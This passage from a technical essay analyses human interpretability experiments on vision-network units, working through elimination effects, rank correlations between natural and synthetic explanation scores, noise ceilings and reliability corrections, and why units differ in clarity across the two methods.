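These percentages understate how often people answered by elimination, because people who can't eliminate an image still guess correctly half the time. If participants answer a share e of the trials by elimination and guess on the rest, accuracy is 0.5 + e/2. The 60.0% accuracy for ResNet-50 then means that participants answered about 20% of the trials by elimination, and the 53.6% for the transformer means about 7%.

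The difference between the networks' baselines affects which one ranks higher. With photographs, people in the 2023 study scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on the transformer. Colin and colleagues measure each score from its own baseline instead of from 50%, which puts the transformer ahead, at 27 points above its baseline compared with 23 for ResNet-50.

That reversal depends on subtracting the baseline, which isn't the only reasonable correction. Suppose that a participant first tries to eliminate an image, then uses any understanding of the strongly activating references, and finally guesses. If elimination works in a share e of trials and understanding independently works in a share u, then

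accuracy = 1 − (1 − e)(1 − u) ÷ 2

Under this model, u is about 0.57 for both ResNet-50 (e = 0.20, accuracy 83%) and the transformer (e = 0.07, accuracy 80%), so the networks are practically tied. The control is good evidence that elimination distorts comparisons between networks, but the corrected order is much less certain.

### Shared cues and inflated agreement

Elimination could also distort the agreement between natural and synthetic scores if it helps more with some units than with others. If it added 10 percentage points to every unit's score under both methods, the two rankings and the correlation between them would not change. But the 60.0% for ResNet-50 is an average, so every unit might gain 10 points, or a fifth of the units might gain 50 points and the rest nothing.

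If some units gain more than others, and gain under both methods, their two scores rise together. Suppose that the scores of unit i are

natural score = Nᵢ + Cᵢ  
synthetic score = Sᵢ + Cᵢ

Here, Nᵢ and Sᵢ reflect what people learn from the strongly activating references of each kind, and Cᵢ is the bonus from cues that both conditions share. Suppose also that Nᵢ and Sᵢ are completely unrelated, so that the two methods don't agree at all about which units are clear. If Nᵢ and Sᵢ each have a standard deviation of 10 points across units, and Cᵢ has one of 5 points and is unrelated to both, the ordinary correlation between the two scores is

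5² ÷ (10² + 5²) = 0.20

A rank correlation would be similar. Shared cues of this fairly modest size would therefore be enough to produce a correlation within the range of .11 to .46 that Zimmermann and colleagues found in their seven networks.

The two conditions might not share this bonus, though. To eliminate a query image, a participant has to see that it resembles the weakly activating references. This should be easier when those references are photographs, since the query images are photographs too. If elimination helped only in the natural condition, it would add variation to only that condition's score and reduce agreement. With the same numbers as before, the correlation would shrink by about a tenth, so a true value of .40 would appear as .36.

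The second experiment by Borowski and colleagues offers some indirect evidence. People tended to do better when they saw weakly activating images alongside strongly activating ones, both with synthetic images and with photographs, though photographs gave the larger improvement. This suggests that elimination works to some extent under both methods, in which case some inflation is likely. The evidence isn't conclusive, because weakly activating images can also clarify what the unit responds to. If the strongly activating images show striped animals and the weakly activating ones show plain animals, a person has good reason to focus on the stripes.

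The 2026 control can't settle the question either, because Colin and colleagues ran it only with photographs, and one of their two networks is a transformer, a type for which the 2023 study has no synthetic scores. A better test would repeat the control with weakly activating images of both kinds and calculate an elimination score for each unit under each method. If the two sets of scores were correlated, researchers could estimate how much of the measured agreement comes from shared cues. Colin and colleagues instead replaced the forced choice with tasks that have no second image to rule out.

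The query photographs are another possible source of inflation. A parrot that fills the frame is easier to connect with feathers than a distant seagull, whether the references are birds or synthetic plumage. In the first laboratory experiment, people without references were close to chance, so the query photographs rarely give the answer away by themselves, but they can still make either explanation easier to apply. Part of this effect is a real property of the unit, because a unit whose strongest photographs all show its feature clearly is easier to understand in practice. The rest depends on which photographs the experimenters drew, and using ten trials per unit helps average that out.

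### Why confidence and intuition can't replace accuracy

Asking people how well they understand a unit would be simpler than testing them. Confidence ratings come close to this, and they are reasonably informative when people see photographs. In the 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues found that with photographs, very confident answers were more often correct than unconfident ones in almost all of the nine networks. With synthetic images, this was true of at most two of seven networks. In the others, people who felt sure were hardly more likely to be right than people who were unsure.

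Ranking units by confidence would therefore mean something different under each method. People were also more confident with photographs in every network that had both kinds of explanation, perhaps partly because photographs are familiar. In the 2021 replication, crowdworkers seemed more confident with synthetic images than the laboratory participants were, but were right less often. Comparisons between networks have the same problem. Colin and colleagues studied six vision transformers in 2026. People were most confident when describing DINOv2's features, but they did worst at pointing to where those features appeared in a new photograph.

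Before the main trials, Borowski and colleagues also showed participants the synthetic images for a unit together with photographs that strongly activate it. Participants used a slider from −100 to +100 to rate how intuitive they found the synthetic images as an explanation of the photographs. The average rating was roughly neutral, but individual ratings varied widely, even though all three units came from a published selection of particularly clear ones. In the second experiment, participants rated the same units again after the main trials, and the ratings rose significantly for only one of the three.

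Even a more consistent version of this rating would be of little use for measuring agreement, because it gives one number for how well the two kinds of picture fit together, and measuring agreement requires a separate score for each kind. The rating also has no correct answer to check against, unlike the forced-choice task, where the network's activations determine which query image is right.

People can also choose the correct image without feeling that they understand it. A few participants described the synthetic images as exhausting to make sense of, and four said their gut feeling was more reliable than careful thought. Borowski and colleagues write that they were often surprised when people chose correctly and don't know how those people did it. Some participants may have found the answer by elimination.

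The same experiments tested whether experts can pick out interpretable units by eye. Nine of the 45 units in the first experiment were chosen because researchers had judged them especially interpretable. People did slightly better on these than on randomly chosen units, but the difference wasn't significant for either photographs or synthetic images taken separately.

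## Computing the rank correlation between the two scores

The 2023 study gave 84 units in each of its seven convolutional networks a natural score and a synthetic score. Spearman correlation summarises each network's 84 pairs of scores as a single number.

### A worked example with six units

To calculate the correlation, an experimenter ranks the units twice, once by each score, and notes the difference d between each unit's two ranks. If no two units share a score, the formula is

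ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of units. Because the differences are squared, one unit that moves four places counts as much as sixteen units that move one place each.

In this invented example, each unit received 30 answers under each method:

| Unit | Natural: correct answers | Synthetic: correct answers | Natural rank | Synthetic rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
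| A | 29 | 22 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 28 | 18 | 2 | 4 | −2 | 4 |
| C | 27 | 24 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 25 | 15 | 4 | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| E | 21 | 20 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| F | 17 | 16 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences sum to 18, so

ρ = 1 − (6 × 18) ÷ (6 × 35) ≈ .49

If the two orders were identical, the sum would be 0 and ρ would be 1. If one were the reverse of the other, the sum would be 70 and ρ would be −1. Unrelated orders give a sum of 35 on average, which corresponds to a ρ of 0. The ρ in the example is about halfway between no relation and perfect agreement.

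Six units are far too few to conclude anything from a correlation of .49. If the two orders were unrelated, one at least that high would still turn up about 18% of the time.

### Why ranks suit these scores

In the example, people answered correctly 82% of the time with photographs and 64% of the time with synthetic images. This average gap of 18 percentage points does not affect ρ, which depends only on the order of the units under each score.

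The more familiar Pearson correlation, r, also ignores a constant gap. Unlike the Spearman correlation, it measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line, and there is little reason to expect a straight line here. No score can exceed 100%, so the natural scores of the clearest units cluster near the top, while their synthetic scores have room to vary. Suppose four units have 30, 29, 28 and 20 correct answers with photographs and 28, 22, 17 and 15 with synthetic images. The order is the same, so the Spearman correlation is 1, but the Pearson correlation is only .76.

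Zimmermann and colleagues expected their scores to lie mostly between 50% and 100%, and wrote that such proportions would almost certainly not be normally distributed. They therefore planned to compare networks with a rank-based test. The same reasoning supports using a rank correlation.

Ranks can exaggerate small differences where many units have similar scores. A unit that drops from 28 to 27 correct answers may fall several places if many units score about the same, while a unit that drops from 18 to 15 may fall only one or two if few do. Spearman correlation then treats the first change as larger, although a single careless click could easily have caused it.

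### Tied scores

With 30 answers, a unit can have one of only 31 scores, from 0 to 30 correct, so at least 54 of a network's 84 units must share their score with another unit. The real number is higher, because few units score much below 15.

The usual solution is to give tied units the average of the ranks they occupy. If unit D had received one more correct answer with synthetic images, it would have tied with unit F at 16. The two units would occupy ranks 5 and 6, so each would get 5.5. The short formula is no longer exact when there are ties, and the experimenter instead calculates the Pearson correlation of the ranks, which is the general definition of Spearman correlation:

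ρ = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) ÷ √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the two ranks of unit i, and x̄ and ȳ are the average ranks. For the changed example, this formula gives .551, while the short formula gives .557. The short formula's error is small with one tie and grows with the number of ties. The extra answer has a larger effect, raising the correlation from .49 to .55. With 84 units, one answer has much less influence, but many more answers could have gone the other way.

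Ties also hide information. If ten units all score 30 out of 30 with photographs, some may still be clearer than others, but the task is too easy to show it. The synthetic scores may separate those ten units, but the photograph scores give no order to compare them with.

### When another coefficient would be better

Kendall's tau compares units two at a time. TIBCO's *Nonparametrics Statistics Notes* describe it as the probability that two units come in the same order under both methods, minus the probability that they come in different orders. Six units make 15 pairs. In the original example, 10 pairs have the same order under both methods and 5 have opposite orders, so

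τ = (10 − 5) ÷ 15 ≈ .33

The Kendall's tau of .33 and the Spearman correlation of .49 describe the same data. The two coefficients are on different scales, so the lower tau doesn't indicate weaker agreement.

*Choosing the Right Correlation Measure*, a course manual, suggests that tau may be more appropriate for samples of fewer than 30 or for data with many ties. A sample of 84 units is large enough for Spearman correlation, but the many ties are a fair reason to use tau-b, which adjusts for them. Tau is also easier to explain, because it is based on whether the two methods rank each pair of units in the same order.

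Pearson correlation suits predicting a unit's synthetic score from its natural score with a straight line, and it can be slightly more precise. In *Comparing the Pearson and Spearman Correlation Coefficients Across Distributions and Sample Sizes*, de Winter, Gosling and Potter (2016) simulated normally distributed data with a true correlation of .2 and found that Spearman's coefficient varied only about 0.7% more between samples than Pearson's. With outliers or unusually many extreme values, Spearman's coefficient was more stable. Scores between 0 and 30 can't contain extreme outliers, so the ceiling at 100% is the better reason for using ranks.

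The choice between Pearson and Spearman correlation may matter little for these data. When Zimmermann and colleagues compared human scores with their automated score in 2024, both correlations across individual units were .80. But that comparison used natural exemplars, and the relation between natural and synthetic scores could be less linear.

### The seven published correlations

Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) calculated the Spearman correlation between natural and synthetic scores for each network. Besides GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and the robust ResNet-50, they tested WideResNet-50, which has more channels per layer than ResNet-50, and the much deeper DenseNet-201. They also tested ConvNeXt-B, a more recent convolutional design and the largest network in the study, and the CLIP ResNet-50, which was trained on 400 million images instead of ImageNet's roughly one million.

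The table gives the published correlations and significance levels. Its intervals come from a standard formula, not from the study.

| Network | Spearman correlation | Published significance level | 95% interval (calculated from the correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | .46 | p < .001 | .27 to .62 |
| GoogLeNet | .37 | p < .001 | .16 to .55 |
| ConvNeXt-B | .31 | p < .01 | .10 to .50 |
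| Robust ResNet-50 | .27 | p < .05 | .05 to .46 |
| DenseNet-201 | .18 | not significant | −.04 to .39 |
| ResNet-50 | .11 | not significant | −.11 to .32 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | .11 | not significant | −.11 to .32 |

All seven correlations are positive, and four differ significantly from zero. With 84 units, a correlation must reach about .21 to be significant at the 5% level. The three lower values are therefore compatible with either no agreement or modest agreement.

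The published significance levels match those from testing each network separately, with no correction for running seven tests. Dividing the 5% threshold by seven, a simple and strict correction, lowers it to about .007. The correlation for the robust ResNet-50, with a p-value of about .013, would then no longer be significant, but the three highest correlations still would be.

A rank correlation is easier to interpret as the share of unit pairs that both methods put in the same order. De Winter and colleagues give formulas that link Spearman's coefficient to Kendall's, which is based on this share. The formulas assume normally distributed scores, which these scores are not, so the estimates are rough. They are about 66% for WideResNet-50 and 54% for ResNet-50, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. For ResNet-50, knowing which of two units is clearer from photographs would therefore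 barely help a researcher predict which is clearer from synthetic images.

### Calculating the intervals

A correlation can't exceed 1, so its estimates don't spread evenly around the true value. The Fisher transformation stretches the scale to make the spread approximately normal. For WideResNet-50, the calculation is:

1. Transform the correlation: z = ½ ln((1 + .46) ÷ (1 − .46)) ≈ .497.
2. Calculate the standard error: √(1.06 ÷ (84 − 3)) ≈ .114.
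3. Go 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which gives .273 and .722.
4. Reverse the transformation, which gives .27 and .62.

The factor 1.06 is a common adjustment for Spearman correlation. Without it, the upper limit would be .61. *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations* (Bonett and Wright, 2000) proposed a more refined standard error that replaces 1.06 with (1 + ρ²/2). This change shifts the limits for WideResNet-50 by less than .01.

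None of these versions deals specifically with the many ties. A bootstrap would be a useful check. It recalculates the correlation on thousands of random samples of 84 units, each drawn with replacement from the original 84, to see how much the result varies. Anyone can run it on the answers in the IMI dataset.

The intervals show how much the result might change with a different random sample of units from the same network, chosen and tested in the same way. That sample would also have 30 answers per unit and the same level of measurement noise, which tends to pull the correlation towards zero. An interval can therefore exclude the correlation that perfectly measured scores would have.

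The interval for WideResNet-50 runs from fairly weak to fairly substantial agreement and overlaps with all the others, so the order of the networks in the table is uncertain. Averaging the seven transformed correlations and converting back gives .26, with a 95% interval of about .18 to .34, which is more precise than the single-network estimates. There is strong evidence of some agreement between the methods for the seven networks taken together, though it is uncertain for several of them individually.

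### "Strong", "moderate" or weak

The study describes the same data differently in three places. It reports "a strong correlation for some models" in the figure caption, calls the correlation "moderate" for a few models in the main text, and says in the discussion that the two methods are only partially correlated.

Published conventions differ in how they label correlations of this size. De Winter and colleagues call a correlation of .2 moderate and .4 strong, which would make WideResNet-50's correlation strong. *Denouncing the use of field-specific effect size distributions to inform magnitude* cites the popular guidelines of the psychologist Jacob Cohen, in which an effect is medium from .3 and large from .5. By that standard, three of the networks show a medium correlation and four a small one. SAS (2023), a maker of statistical software, recommends cutoffs for rank correlations based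 on a 2018 article by Schober, Boer and Schwarte. In that article, correlations from .10 to .39 are weak and those from .40 to .69 are moderate, so WideResNet-50's correlation is moderate and the other six are weak.

Cohen recommended his cutoffs only for cases where there is no better basis for judgement. There is a better basis here, because the two scores are supposed to measure much the same thing. De Winter and colleagues note that correlations in social psychology average about .21, and that only conceptually similar variables, such as intelligence test scores and school performance, correlate as highly as .8. A correlation of .46 would be impressive between a personality trait and later behaviour, but it is low for two tests of how well people understand the same unit, unless noise accounts for much of the shortfall. It is fair to call the highest value "moderate", but misleading to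 call any of the seven "strong".

### No later measurements

The correlations come from a paper that Zimmermann and colleagues released as a preprint in July 2023 and that NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, accepted in October. As of late 2026, no later study appears to have published a correlation between natural and synthetic scores across individual units.

Several studies came close to computing this correlation. Geirhos and colleagues tested whether units are easier to understand when the optimisation of their synthetic images follows a straighter path. Human scores had a Spearman correlation of −.36 with the amount of turning in the first few steps, so straighter paths went with higher scores. This correlation is with a property of the optimisation, not with scores from another kind of explanation. The 2024 work on automated scores also covered synthetic images, but for these it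 reported only how well the automated and human averages matched across networks. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which 174 people predicted a network's behaviour with different kinds of synthetic image or with none, but it had no condition with photographs.

A new study would need more units to estimate the correlation precisely. De Winter and colleagues cite simulations in which correlations rarely became stable enough with fewer than 150 observations. Narrowing the interval for a low correlation to about .10 on either side takes roughly 410 units by the formula above. With 30 answers per unit under each method, that comes to 24,600 answers per network, which would cost about $3,000 at the rate Zimmermann and colleagues estimated for testing all of GoogLeNet.

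## How much of the disagreement is measurement noise

Even if two explanation methods truly ranked a network's units in the same order, their measured scores could have a correlation well below 1, because each score comes from only 30 answers. Noise must therefore account for some of the gap between 1 and the seven observed correlations, which range from .11 to .46.

### The uncertainty of a single score

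A unit's true score is the share of correct answers it would receive from an unlimited number of people. With 30 independent answers, the measured score has a standard error of 7.3 percentage points if the true score is 80%, which is typical for photographs, and 8.7 points if it is 65%, which is plausible for synthetic images.

An error of 7 or 8 percentage points is large compared with the differences between many units. Suppose one unit has a true score of 80% and another has 85%. With 30 answers each, the first unit will score higher about a quarter of the time, and the two will tie about an eighth of the time. Many positions in both rankings are therefore partly due to chance, and the random errors in one ranking are mostly unrelated to those in the other.

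### Reliability and Spearman's correction

Reliability is the share of the variation in measured scores that reflects real differences between units. Write a unit's natural score as x = X + e and its synthetic score as y = Y + f, where X and Y are the true scores and e and f are the errors. Then

reliability of x = variance of X ÷ variance of x

and likewise for y. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true scores, they don't affect the covariance, so the covariance of x and y equals that of X and Y. They do increase the variance of both scores, and a correlation is a covariance divided by the square root of the two variances. It follows that

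observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

and therefore

true correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

Charles Spearman published this correction for attenuation in 1904. The square root is the noise ceiling, the observed correlation expected if the true correlation were 1.

The correction is derived for Pearson correlation and is only approximate for rank correlations, as *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) notes when applying related formulas to rankings of survey results. This alone makes the corrected values for the seven networks rough.

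### An illustrative correction

To calculate reliability, one needs to know how much the scores vary between units. The pilot study by Zimmermann and colleagues found a standard deviation of .15 for both explanation methods. If the measured scores in the main study vary by the same amount, their variance is .15² = .0225, and the reliabilities are:

- Natural: 1 − .073² ÷ .0225 ≈ .76
- Synthetic: 1 − .087² ÷ .0225 ≈ .66

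The noise ceiling is then √(.76 × .66) ≈ .71. Dividing by it raises WideResNet-50's correlation from .46 to about .65, GoogLeNet's from .37 to about .52, and those of ResNet-50 and CLIP ResNet-50 from .11 to about .15. A more exact calculation, which accounts for very clear units having less noise than average ones, raises the ceiling to .74 and lowers WideResNet-50's corrected correlation to about .63.

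These figures are only illustrative, because the pilot tested laboratory members on just two networks. Crowdworkers judging CLIP ResNet-50 may produce a quite different spread of scores.

The standard deviation of the synthetic scores matters most. It could be below .15 if many units score close to the guessing level of 50%, or above .15 if misleading synthetic images push some units' scores below 50%. The following table varies only this standard deviation, keeping the natural reliability at .76 and the average synthetic score at 65%.

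| Standard deviation of synthetic scores | Synthetic reliability | Noise ceiling | .46 becomes | .37 becomes | .11 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .20 | .81 | .79 | .59 | .47 | .14 |
| .15 | .66 | .71 | .65 | .52 | .15 |
| .12 | .47 | .60 | .77 | .62 | .18 |
| .10 | .24 | .43 | 1.07 | .86 | .26 |

A true correlation cannot exceed 1, but the last row can show 1.07 because the observed .46 is uncertain and dividing by a small number magnifies any error. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026), which studies components of language models, treats an effect as unresolvable if its split-half reliability (the correlation between measurements from two halves of the data) is below .3. A low correlation with such an effect is not evidence of no association. If the synthetic scores were as noisy as in the last row, the same caution would apply to ResNet-50's .11.

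Still, noise is unlikely to explain all of the disagreement. The seven correlations average .26, with a 95% interval of about .18 to .34. The whole interval lies below even the .43 ceiling in the last row. The ceiling would be .26 only if the synthetic scores had a standard deviation of about .091. Chance alone would produce .087 if every unit were equally clear, so the synthetic scores would have to contain almost no real differences between units.

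*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) makes the same argument about language models. It measured which questions each model answered differently after irrelevant text was added to the prompt, and found almost no correlation between models. On one benchmark the reliabilities were all at least .75, so noise could not have hidden a substantial correlation there.

### The published noise ceiling of .82

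In 2024, Zimmermann and colleagues published a noise ceiling of .82, but for a different comparison. They wanted to know how well their automated score, the Machine Interpretability Score, could match human scores. A noise-free predictor doesn't weaken the correlation, so the ceiling depends on only one reliability:

- One noisy score and a noise-free predictor: ceiling = √(reliability)
- Two noisy scores: ceiling = √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

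A ceiling of .82 for a noise-free predictor corresponds to a reliability of .82² ≈ .67. If natural and synthetic scores both had this reliability, the ceiling for the correlation between them would be .67. Correcting for this would raise WideResNet-50's correlation from .46 to .68, whereas dividing by .82, which treats one set of scores as noise-free, would give only .56. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) calculates both kinds of ceiling when it compares human ratings of images with networks' predictions. One is the square root of the human reliability, and the other is lower because it also allows for noise in the networks' predictions.

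According to *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?*, split-half reliability is the largest share of variance that a model could explain, but many researchers treat it as the highest correlation that a perfect model could reach. That correlation is the square root of the reliability. If the reliability is .67, a perfect model could reach a correlation of .82, so a model with a correlation of .67 still has room to improve.

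The published description of how the .82 was calculated is incomplete. Zimmermann and colleagues describe running 1,000 simulations with 30 answers per unit, in which each human answer is correct with a probability equal to the unit's measured score. They then correlate the simulated scores with the automated ones. As described, this procedure should give a correlation below the .80 between the automated and measured scores, because the measured scores already contain noise and the simulation adds more. They may have used the automated scores as the true probabilities instead, but they don't say so.

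The correlation of .80 is more informative than the ceiling because it puts a lower bound on the reliability of the human scores here, however the ceiling was calculated. Apart from sampling error, a predictor's correlation with a noisy score can't exceed the square root of that score's reliability, so the reliability must be at least about .80² = .64.

Neither .82 nor .64 applies directly to a single network. Both come from Pearson correlations across all units in the IMI dataset, and they don't measure the reliability of synthetic scores because they use only natural exemplars. The human data cover 14 conditions, because two of the nine networks were tested in several settings, and the appendix doesn't list which conditions the ceiling includes. Pooling conditions tends to raise reliability, since differences between the averages of networks or settings count as real variation. Those differences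 are absent within GoogLeNet alone, so the reliability there may be lower.

### Shared trials and different people

A unit's 30 answers are not fully independent, because they come from ten trials with three answers each. The variance of its score is therefore

p(1 − p) ÷ 30 × (1 + 2c)

where p is the unit's true score and c is the correlation between two people's answers to the same trial, within one unit. If c is 0, this is the usual formula for independent answers. Suppose that c is .25, which for a unit with a score of 80% means that its trials differ in difficulty with a standard deviation of 20 points. The variance is then 50% larger, and the standard errors grow from .073 to .089 and from .087 to .107. With the pilot's standard deviation of .15, the noise ceiling falls from .71 to .56, and WideResNet-50's corrected correlation rises from .65 to .81. The low correlations still stay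 low, with .11 becoming about .20.

Using the same query photographs in a unit's natural and synthetic trials would inflate the correlation, because the errors of the two scores would then be related, and Spearman's correction assumes they are unrelated. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, describe a similar problem with two measures of how difficult a training image is for a network. When both measures came from the same training run, their errors had a correlation of .28, so Li and Ni took them from different runs. The equivalent here would be to calculate a unit's natural score from five of its trials and its synthetic score from trials with other query photographs. This wouldn't remove lasting influences such as answering by elimination, which the correction counts as real agreement and magnifies.

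Differences between judges are a smaller problem. Thirty different people judged each unit and gave one answer each, so the simple formula already accounts for the chance of getting good or bad judges. The same people judged many units, so the errors of different units are slightly correlated, but this doesn't make any one unit's score much less certain.

### Estimating reliability from the IMI dataset

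The answers in the *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* dataset make it possible to estimate reliability without borrowing a standard deviation from the pilot. The usual method is to split the data in half and see whether both halves rank the units similarly. For one network and one explanation method, a researcher would:

1. Take the answers that passed the quality checks and group them by unit and trial.
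2. Randomly divide each unit's ten trials into two sets of five, and calculate a score from each set.
3. Correlate the two sets of scores across the 84 units.
4. Repeat the split several thousand times and average the correlations.
5. Convert the average, r, into the reliability of the full score with the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r ÷ (1 + r).

The last step is necessary because each half has only 15 answers, so its noise variance is twice that of the full score. For example, a split-half correlation of .50 implies a reliability of .67 for the full 30 answers. The same calculation gives the reliability for the other explanation method, and the noise ceiling is the square root of the product of the two reliabilities.

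All three answers to a trial should go in the same half. If they were split, a confusing trial would lower both half-scores and look like a real property of the unit. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) show in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* that noise shared between repeated measurements inflates every common estimate of the ceiling, because it is mistaken for signal.

A single split can give an unusually high or low result by chance. *Methods to split cognitive task data for estimating split-half reliability* (Pronk, Molenaar and colleagues, 2021) reviews ways to split data from cognitive tests and favours averaging over many random splits, citing a recommended minimum of 5,000. It also advises balancing the conditions of a test between the halves. *Reaction time task reliability is more accurately computed* (2024) similarly recommends giving each half about the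 same number of trials for every stimulus. In the IMI data, this means giving each half five trials from every unit. The answers to each pair of query images shouldn't be divided between the halves unless the researcher is interested only in those particular pairs.

A variance calculation avoids the random splits:

reliability = 1 − (average variance between a unit's trials ÷ 10) ÷ variance of the unit scores

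Each trial's result is the share of its three answers that were correct. This calculation automatically includes the extra noise from confusing trials. Maier and colleagues found that the variance and split-half methods gave nearly the same results on recordings of brain activity, and they recommend the variance method for averaged measurements.

The corrected correlation is imprecise with either method. If the scores are roughly normal, a standard formula that Li and Ni use gives a 95% interval of about .55 to .76 for a reliability of .66 estimated from 84 units with ten trials each. The observed correlation is also uncertain. Even if the ceiling were known to be exactly .71, the interval for the corrected correlation would run from .38 to .87 for WideResNet-50, which has the highest correlation, and from −.15 to .45 for ResNet-50, which has the lowest, so the two intervals would still overlap.

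When reliabilities are low, the correction can produce impossible correlations. Li and Ni compared two measures of difficulty within each of 100 classes of images, and in 70 classes the corrected correlation was above 1 or below −1. They also prove that the correction's mean squared error is infinite, because an estimated reliability can fall arbitrarily close to zero. They propose correcting only when both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then replacing each estimate with the upper end of its confidence interval. With the illustrative reliabilities of .76 and .66, upper ends of about .83 and .76 would raise the correlation of .46 to .58 instead of .65. In simulations with 500 units, their rule more than halved the error of the uncorrected correlation.

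### More answers, more trials or more units

Collecting more answers per unit raises the ceiling. With the illustrative reliabilities, 60 answers per unit under each method would raise it from .71 to .83, and 120 would raise it to about .91. These gains require the number of trials to grow in the same proportion, because extra answers to the same ten trials can't average out differences between trials.

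A researcher could also reduce noise without paying for more answers by using 30 trials per unit with one answer each instead of ten trials with three. In the example with c = .25, this would bring the standard error at 80% correct back down from .089 to .073. However, each unit would need reference and query images from further down its activation ranking. With ImageNet's training set, 30 trials would use the top 300 photographs out of more than a million, so the images would still be extreme.

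Adding units usually improves an estimate of agreement more than collecting additional answers for the same units. Suppose the true correlation is about .37, the average of the seven networks after the illustrative correction. For the same total number of answers, doubling the number of units to 168 would give an interval of about .20 on either side of the corrected estimate, while doubling the answers for the original 84 units would give about .23.

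Narrowing the interval to ±.10 would take about 800 units per network. That is roughly twice the 410 needed for an uncorrected correlation, because dividing by a ceiling of .71 widens the interval by about 40%. With 30 answers per unit under each method, each network would need 48,000 answers, which would cost about $6,000 at the rate estimated for GoogLeNet.

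## Why one method can make a unit clear and the other cannot

Noise is unlikely to explain all of the disagreement between natural and synthetic scores, so some units are probably clearer from one kind of picture than from the other. Borowski and colleagues examined the 45 units of their first experiment one at a time to look for reasons.

### Two units with opposite results

GoogLeNet consists mostly of modules in which filters of several sizes are applied in parallel. One of the 45 units belongs to the 5 × 5 filters of layer 4d, in the second half of the network. Four of the ten participants chose the right query image for it when they saw synthetic images, and nine did when they saw photographs. For a unit from the 5 × 5 filters of layer 5b, the last of these modules, nine participants chose correctly with synthetic images and four with photographs. The 4d unit was the hardest in the experiment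 with synthetic images, and the 5b unit was the hardest with photographs.

With only ten answers, the accuracy estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for a unit's true accuracy runs from 12% to 74% after four correct answers and from 55% to almost 100% after nine, so the two overlap. The same ten people judged each unit with both kinds of picture, and an exact test that accounts for this gives p-values of at least .06 for both units. These are also the most extreme cases out of 45, which exaggerates the differences.

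The 4d unit's low score with synthetic images may be due to chance. If all 45 units were equally clear from synthetic images, at the average accuracy of 82%, at least one would still get four or fewer correct answers in about 15% of experiments. With photographs, at 92%, this would happen in about 0.2%, so the 5b unit's low score very probably means that it is harder than average to understand from photographs.

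Borowski and colleagues thought both units were difficult because the pictures in the low-scoring set varied too much. They also found it hard to identify any concept in the synthetic images for the 4d unit and were unsure what to compare.

### References with too little in common

A participant has to find what the nine strongly activating pictures share. For the units that everyone got right under both methods, the shared feature was usually a clear object part or shape, such as round rather than angular. Variety among photographs often helps, but it makes the task harder when the shared feature is small, such as an eye, and the rest of each photograph draws attention away from it.

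Variety in natural exemplars comes from the dataset, while much of the variety in synthetic images comes from the diversity term in the optimisation. Too much variety should lower a unit's score under the method that produces it. There is little reason to expect both methods to show too much variety in the same units, so their rankings will agree less.

Pictures can also give conflicting hints. For a unit in layer 4a, the strongly activating synthetic images contained eyes and earthy colours, while the weakly activating ones contained eyes and shapes like limbs. One participant had to match these with a photograph of a frog, which fits both descriptions. Yet eight of ten people were right about this unit with synthetic images and nine with photographs, so an explanation that looks confusing to a researcher doesn't necessarily produce a low score.

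### Features that people have no concept for

Some units seem to respond to something that no ordinary concept covers. This should lower both scores, so the two methods tend to agree that such units are unclear.

The two scores need not fall equally, though. The query images are photographs, and a participant can sometimes match them to other photographs by their general look, without being able to say what they have in common. Synthetic images resemble the queries less, so a unit with no nameable feature may keep a fairly good natural score while its synthetic score falls close to 50%.

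### Features that always appear together

Photographs can make it unclear what activates a unit when the cause appears alongside something else. *Feature Visualization* gives three examples from GoogLeNet in which photographs alone don't show whether a unit responds to baseballs or stripes, animal faces or snouts, or clouds or fluffiness. The synthetic images suggest the narrower description in each case.

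Ambiguous photographs often won't lower the natural score, for the same reason that someone who mistakes the feather unit for a bird unit still gets most answers right. The synthetic score may even be lower than the natural one, because the participant has to recognise a patch of stripes in a photograph of a ball. Ambiguous photographs lower the natural score mainly when the misleading companion also appears in the weakly activating query image. For example, a person who thinks the feather unit responds to blue sky could wrongly choose a photograph of an aeroplane.

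Synthetic images can also include features that merely accompany the one a unit represents. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer argue in *VITAL* that a unit for an animal's facial features can become correlated with grass, because most training photographs show animals outdoors. Ordinary activation maximisation doesn't discourage such backgrounds, so grass may appear in the synthetic image as well. The natural exemplars and the synthetic image would then mislead people in the same way, and both could still score highly.

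### Units with several meanings

*Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) describes a unit near the end of ResNet-50 that responds to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. MACO's image for this unit mixed cauliflower patterns with parts of clocks. Other synthetic images may leave out one of a unit's meanings.

A missing meaning should usually lower scores more with synthetic images than with photographs. Suppose 80% of the unit's strongest photographs show clocks and 20% show cauliflowers, and experimenters draw the references and the query image from them at random. The nine reference photographs will include no cauliflower in 0.8⁹ ≈ 13% of trials. This matters only when the query image shows a cauliflower, which happens in a fifth of trials, so the references lack the relevant meaning in about 2.7% of all trials. If participants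 guess in those trials, the natural score falls by 1.3 percentage points. If all nine synthetic images show clocks, participants have to guess in every cauliflower trial, and the synthetic score falls by 10 points.

With five equally common meanings, the losses would be about 7 points for photographs and 40 points for synthetic images that show only one of the five. Colin and colleagues showed that participants can often rule out the other query image, so these are upper estimates.

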